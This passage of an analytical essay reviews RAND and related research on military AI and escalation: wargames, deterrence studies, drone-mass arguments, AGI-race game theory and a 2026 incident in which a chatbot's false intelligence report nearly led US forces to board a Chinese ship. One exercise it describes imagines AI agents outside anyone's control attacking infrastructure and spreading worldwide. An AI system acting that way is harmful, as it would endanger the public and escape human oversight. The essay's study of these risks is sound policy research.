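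Running the same model more often would not fix this. League and Dawson compare doing so to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong weight. They propose a few hundred games with one fixed version of one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the format of the moves separately. They also want to find out when models recite memorized history instead of reasoning. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before. A model that repeats history this way would be a poor guide to a future war in East Asia.

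Like Red in the last version, China started the RAND game determined to get its way. That aim alone could have pushed the game towards war, with or without autonomous weapons.

### The Chinese ship in the Middle East

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military falsely stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

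Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, recounts the events as CNN reported them. An analyst at US Special Operations Command questioned an AI chatbot, using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made the mistake look like ordinary intelligence work.

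The military sent up aircraft, and two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. The operation stopped when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and discovered the chatbot's error. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. One source said that the episode "almost started a war", but nobody can know how China would have responded to a boarding. The public account depends on anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and US Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

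Both the incident and the game show the danger of people acting on machine output they do not understand. In the game, China's AI made a move that baffled the other side, whereas in the Middle East, a chatbot misled the side using it, and people then decided to send up the aircraft. Nothing had to happen at machine speed, and officials had enough time to check the evidence and call off the boarding.

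In Fukuda's classification, the chatbot would count as slow software with a person in the loop, which he considers a limited risk. But people were in the loop at several stages, and the false report still led to the launch of aircraft.

American intelligence made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. A search in a Saudi port found none. A single near miss cannot show whether AI makes such errors more common, but AI may well make a false report quicker to produce and harder to recognise. CNN found that US military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

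## RAND's later work on AI and strategic stability

In 2020, Wong and her co-authors recommended that researchers extend deterrence theory to cover AI and autonomous systems, and run more wargames at the operational and strategic levels, which deal with whole campaigns and national policy instead of single battles. They also recommended assessing how likely new systems and new operating concepts, the military's term for ideas about how a force will fight, are to cause escalation. RAND warned that planning had fallen behind the technology and needed to catch up before these systems met in a real conflict.

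RAND researchers have since published on all four subjects, but for different sponsors and mostly to answer broader questions. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Geist and Lohn had already drawn on three workshops to argue that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what rivals believe it can do as on what it can do. RAND also does classified studies, so it may have followed its own advice further than its published work shows.

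### Deterrence theory

In *Disrupting Deterrence*, a study commissioned by the US Air Force, Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues (2022) examined how eight emerging technologies would affect deterrence over about twenty years. They drew their criteria from American strategy documents and the literature on deterrence, and studied how China and Russia think about deterrence. They then considered whether the technologies would make American threats less credible or relations between rivals less stable, how competitors' views of deterrence might alter these effects, and what the technologies would do in combination. They acknowledge that no such assessment can be definitive. The study identifies risks but does not estimate how likely they are.

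The study's main finding is that a single technology typically contributes to a failure of deterrence but is not the main cause. The danger is greatest when several technologies together worsen the classic causes of failure. For example, an aggressor might attack many parts of a society at once, believing it could paralyse the defender long enough to take what it wanted. According to the study, realistic threats to American deterrence are largely limited to Taiwan and the South China Sea.

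Mazarr and colleagues' work qualifies the 2020 finding on speed. If they are right, fast machines may hasten a war, but the war will usually have other causes. They also partly support the finding, because they see very significant risks, especially to stability, when several forms of automation interact. People would have the least time to step in when two automated forces react to each other. But interaction can cause trouble at any speed if each machine treats the other's response as a new provocation.

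Mazarr and colleagues are less reassuring than Fukuda about AI that advises commanders. They think such systems could encourage more frequent hostile acts in the "gray zone", below the threshold of major war. The one-ship blockade in Wong's game, a low-level act of coercion directed by an AI, was close to this.

RAND later advised the Air Force to study rivals' perceptions first and technology second. In the wargame, for example, knowing exactly what China's drones could do would not have helped anyone predict how Japan would react to the sinking of the freighter.

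The researchers finished the study in September 2020, earlier than its date suggests, and did not revise it after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It therefore does not consider that war, in which both sides have used drones in enormous numbers.

Two years later, the British government asked RAND's European arm how military AI might create risks and opportunities at the strategic level. Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) had a month to review the literature and interview 54 officials and outside experts for *Strategic competition in the age of AI*. They listed escalation among their priority risks, along with AI's effects on nuclear deterrence and on the balance between attack and defence, but one of their most important findings was that all of AI's effects are deeply uncertain. The study therefore does more to identify what needs research than to develop a theory of deterrence.

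Black and colleagues propose that Britain develop transparency and confidence-building measures with allies and with competitors such as China, to reduce the risk of escalation. One such measure might be an agreed way for a government to say that a machine had acted against its wishes. In the wargame, such a channel could at least have let the Americans ask what the lone destroyer was for, although they would have had to decide whether to believe the answer.

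The theory remains unfinished, and in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) still call for a research agenda that includes AI's effects on crisis management and deterrence.

### New systems

RAND's published work has done less to meet the recommendation on new systems. A navy about to buy an unmanned submarine hunter needs to know how a rival would react to that machine in a particular sea, but Mazarr and colleagues assessed whole areas of technology, such as automation and unmanned systems. A missile defence system and a loitering weapon can both count as automation, yet Wong's grid separates them by speed.

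In 2025 RAND published, with a user guide, ROMANCER, a model for assessing the risk that a nuclear crisis will escalate. Its purpose is close to what Wong and her colleagues recommended, but they were concerned with conventional conflict, where decisions about a drone or a port come long before anyone considers nuclear weapons.

RAND's publications also seem to differ on whether unmanned systems are good for deterrence. The 2020 report suggested that manned systems may deter better. Mazarr and colleagues think the United States could strengthen deterrence by combining unmanned aircraft, precision weapons and AI decision support to threaten any advancing force. These systems deter in different ways. A crew deters because killing it may bring its country into the war, whereas a network of drones deters if the attacker expects to lose its ships before they arrive. A drone force could therefore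 be good at stopping an invasion of Taiwan but do little to discourage someone from shooting down a single drone.

### New operating concepts

In January 2026, RAND published its fullest work on how forces might fight with AI, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Zachary Burdette and six colleagues. They assessed how AI could change the contests between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence and defence. They concluded that the US military should look for ways to use AI to exploit mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience.

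The case for mass uses the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. In this model, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a larger force fires more weapons and gives the enemy more targets. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives the report's example of 300 excellent autonomous jets against 950 simpler drones. If each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone, the jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

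A force of robotic fighters could also be cheaper. According to ScienceBlog, the report estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that ratio, 950 of the robotic fighters would cost about as much as 202 J-20s.

In this model, speed is one form of quality. If faster reactions let each aircraft destroy targets at twice the rate, the benefit is only equal to having 41% more aircraft, since 1.41 squared is about 2. A military that can build cheap drones by the hundred may therefore gain more from numbers than from faster decisions. The model is crude because it assumes that all the aircraft can find and fire at each other from the start. A side that sees and shoots first might destroy many drones before they can fire back.

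Mass could have mixed effects on escalation. A country that plans to lose drones may not retaliate when it loses a few. If the allies in Wong's game had expected to lose some of their anti-submarine aircraft, they might have left the Chinese submarine alone. But an opponent may misjudge how many losses a country will accept.

Burdette and colleagues favour mission command, in which senior leaders set the objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. ScienceBlog reports that they do not expect AI to replace this with one very intelligent machine at headquarters or with swarms that decide everything for themselves, because commanders are limited more by a lack of information than by a lack of brainpower. Headquarters and front-line units each know things the other does not, and AI makes both more capable without removing that difference.

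This weakens the military case for machine speed, because a program that decides in a second from a false picture of the battlefield only makes its mistake sooner. The authors also expect battlefield information to stay poor, because AI will help forces hide as well as search. It could direct swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic and time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage. They note that combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, so no known method solves every case quickly. However, this concerns the hardest cases, and an approximate picture may often be good enough to fire on.

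None of this refutes the 2020 finding. Missile defence and cyber defence still have to be fast, and governments may hand other decisions to machines because they fear being slower than a rival, even if speed gives little real advantage. The report's advice on deception could also worsen the problem Wong described. A country that broadcasts many false messages will find it harder to get a true one believed, and if it pulls its ships back to calm a crisis, the other side may suspect another trick.

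Burdette and colleagues are mainly concerned with how to fight well, whereas Wong and her co-authors wanted to know which ways of fighting are likely to start or widen a war, and the answers can conflict. RAND researchers who studied the prospect of China adopting mission command warned that it could make the Chinese military more aggressive and less coordinated in a crisis. American officers would presumably use their freedom differently, but Beijing might have the same worry about them. A full assessment of mission command would have to weigh its value in battle against this danger.

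### More games

RAND published another set of wargame results in December 2020, in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to see how robotic combat vehicles would perform in a fight between American and Russian companies, units of roughly a hundred soldiers. Players fought one baseline game and one with AI. The rules allowed countermeasures such as jamming. Compared with fully autonomous and crewed vehicles, the remotely operated ones had weaknesses that the enemy could easily exploit.

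The result fits Laird's point about jamming, which gives armies a reason other than speed to take people out of the loop. But a commander may have no way to recall an autonomous vehicle once it has lost contact.

The players used the robotic vehicles for armed reconnaissance, often explicitly as bait. This makes sense once a battle has begun, because the enemy reveals its position by firing and nobody dies. Before a war, the same tactic would be much more dangerous, since it invites the other side to fire the first shot. Tarraf and colleagues studied tactics and how to specify better machines, not that danger, so their game did not meet the recommendation for games at higher levels.

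*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of "Robot Insurgency", a two-hour RAND exercise. A total of 50 players, including current and former officials, took the roles of the US president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had turned vehicles, drones and robots against the public and damaged water and power systems, leaving 26 people dead in Los Angeles. The players did not know at first who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

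In every run, the players debated who was behind the attack, because the best responses to each suspect were incompatible. If China had done it, they would consider it an act of war and want to move quickly to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they would want China in an international coalition. A rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, and mobilising against China on a wrong guess would make that cooperation very difficult.

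The players also said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. Similarly, in the third round of the CSIS experiment, players who knew less about a rival's AI retaliated more forcefully. Smith and colleagues do report some steps that would be sensible whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

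Wong's American players knew that China had sent the destroyer but not why, whereas the players in 2025 did not at first know whom to deter. Even after they learned that AI agents were responsible, the agents had no known motives and did not communicate. Deterrence theory has little to offer in such a case because there is nobody to threaten or reassure.

Four runs are better than one for finding which problems recur, but RAND wrote both turns of the crisis in advance, changed the scenario slightly between runs, and had no version without AI for comparison. The exercise also did not test the effect of machine speed, because the players had about as long to talk as they would have had in a crisis caused by people.

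### The race towards more advanced AI

"Robot Insurgency" belongs to a series about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term that often means AI able to do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In this work, the speed that matters is mostly how fast AI develops over months or years, rather than how fast a weapon decides within seconds.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* describes an exercise about a race between the United States and China to build AGI. The players' views on whether the winner would gain a lasting advantage influenced how seriously they considered measures that might speed up American AI but make a crisis less stable. This resembles the logic of a first strike, in that a government has more reason to take risks if it believes that coming second means permanent defeat.

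RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but whatever one does, the other does better by sabotaging its programme, so both choose sabotage. Further versions of the model add repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike.

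In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should aim to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. They propose making the US AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. The strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, such as missile submarines that could survive a first strike.

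Resilience changes the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, because sabotage is less tempting if the victim can restore its data centres in a few weeks. The strategy also depends on AGI not giving its first owner an immediate and overwhelming advantage. Burdette's report, which Frelinger and Mueller co-wrote, gives some reason to doubt such an advantage, since it argues that even a superintelligent machine cannot analyse information it does not have. That argument concerns the battlefield, however, and a country might gain a decisive lead in other ways, such as through its economy.

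In *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), James Black, the first author of the British study, argues that military AI could make weapons more lethal, spread quickly and strengthen armed groups, all of which would increase instability unless governments manage the technology carefully. He wants them to use hard and soft power to reduce the risks of competition and avoid unintended escalation. Frelinger and Mueller would prepare the United States to withstand a dangerous race, while Black also wants to make the race less dangerous. A government could do both, though a rival might see some measures to counter its AI-enabled forces as preparations for an attack.

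In July 2026, Jackson also argued in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that national AI strategy should centre on resilience and risk management. Resilience would also help with Wong's original problem if it gave leaders the confidence to wait. A government that expects its forces and networks to survive a first attack has less need to let machines respond before anyone knows what has happened.
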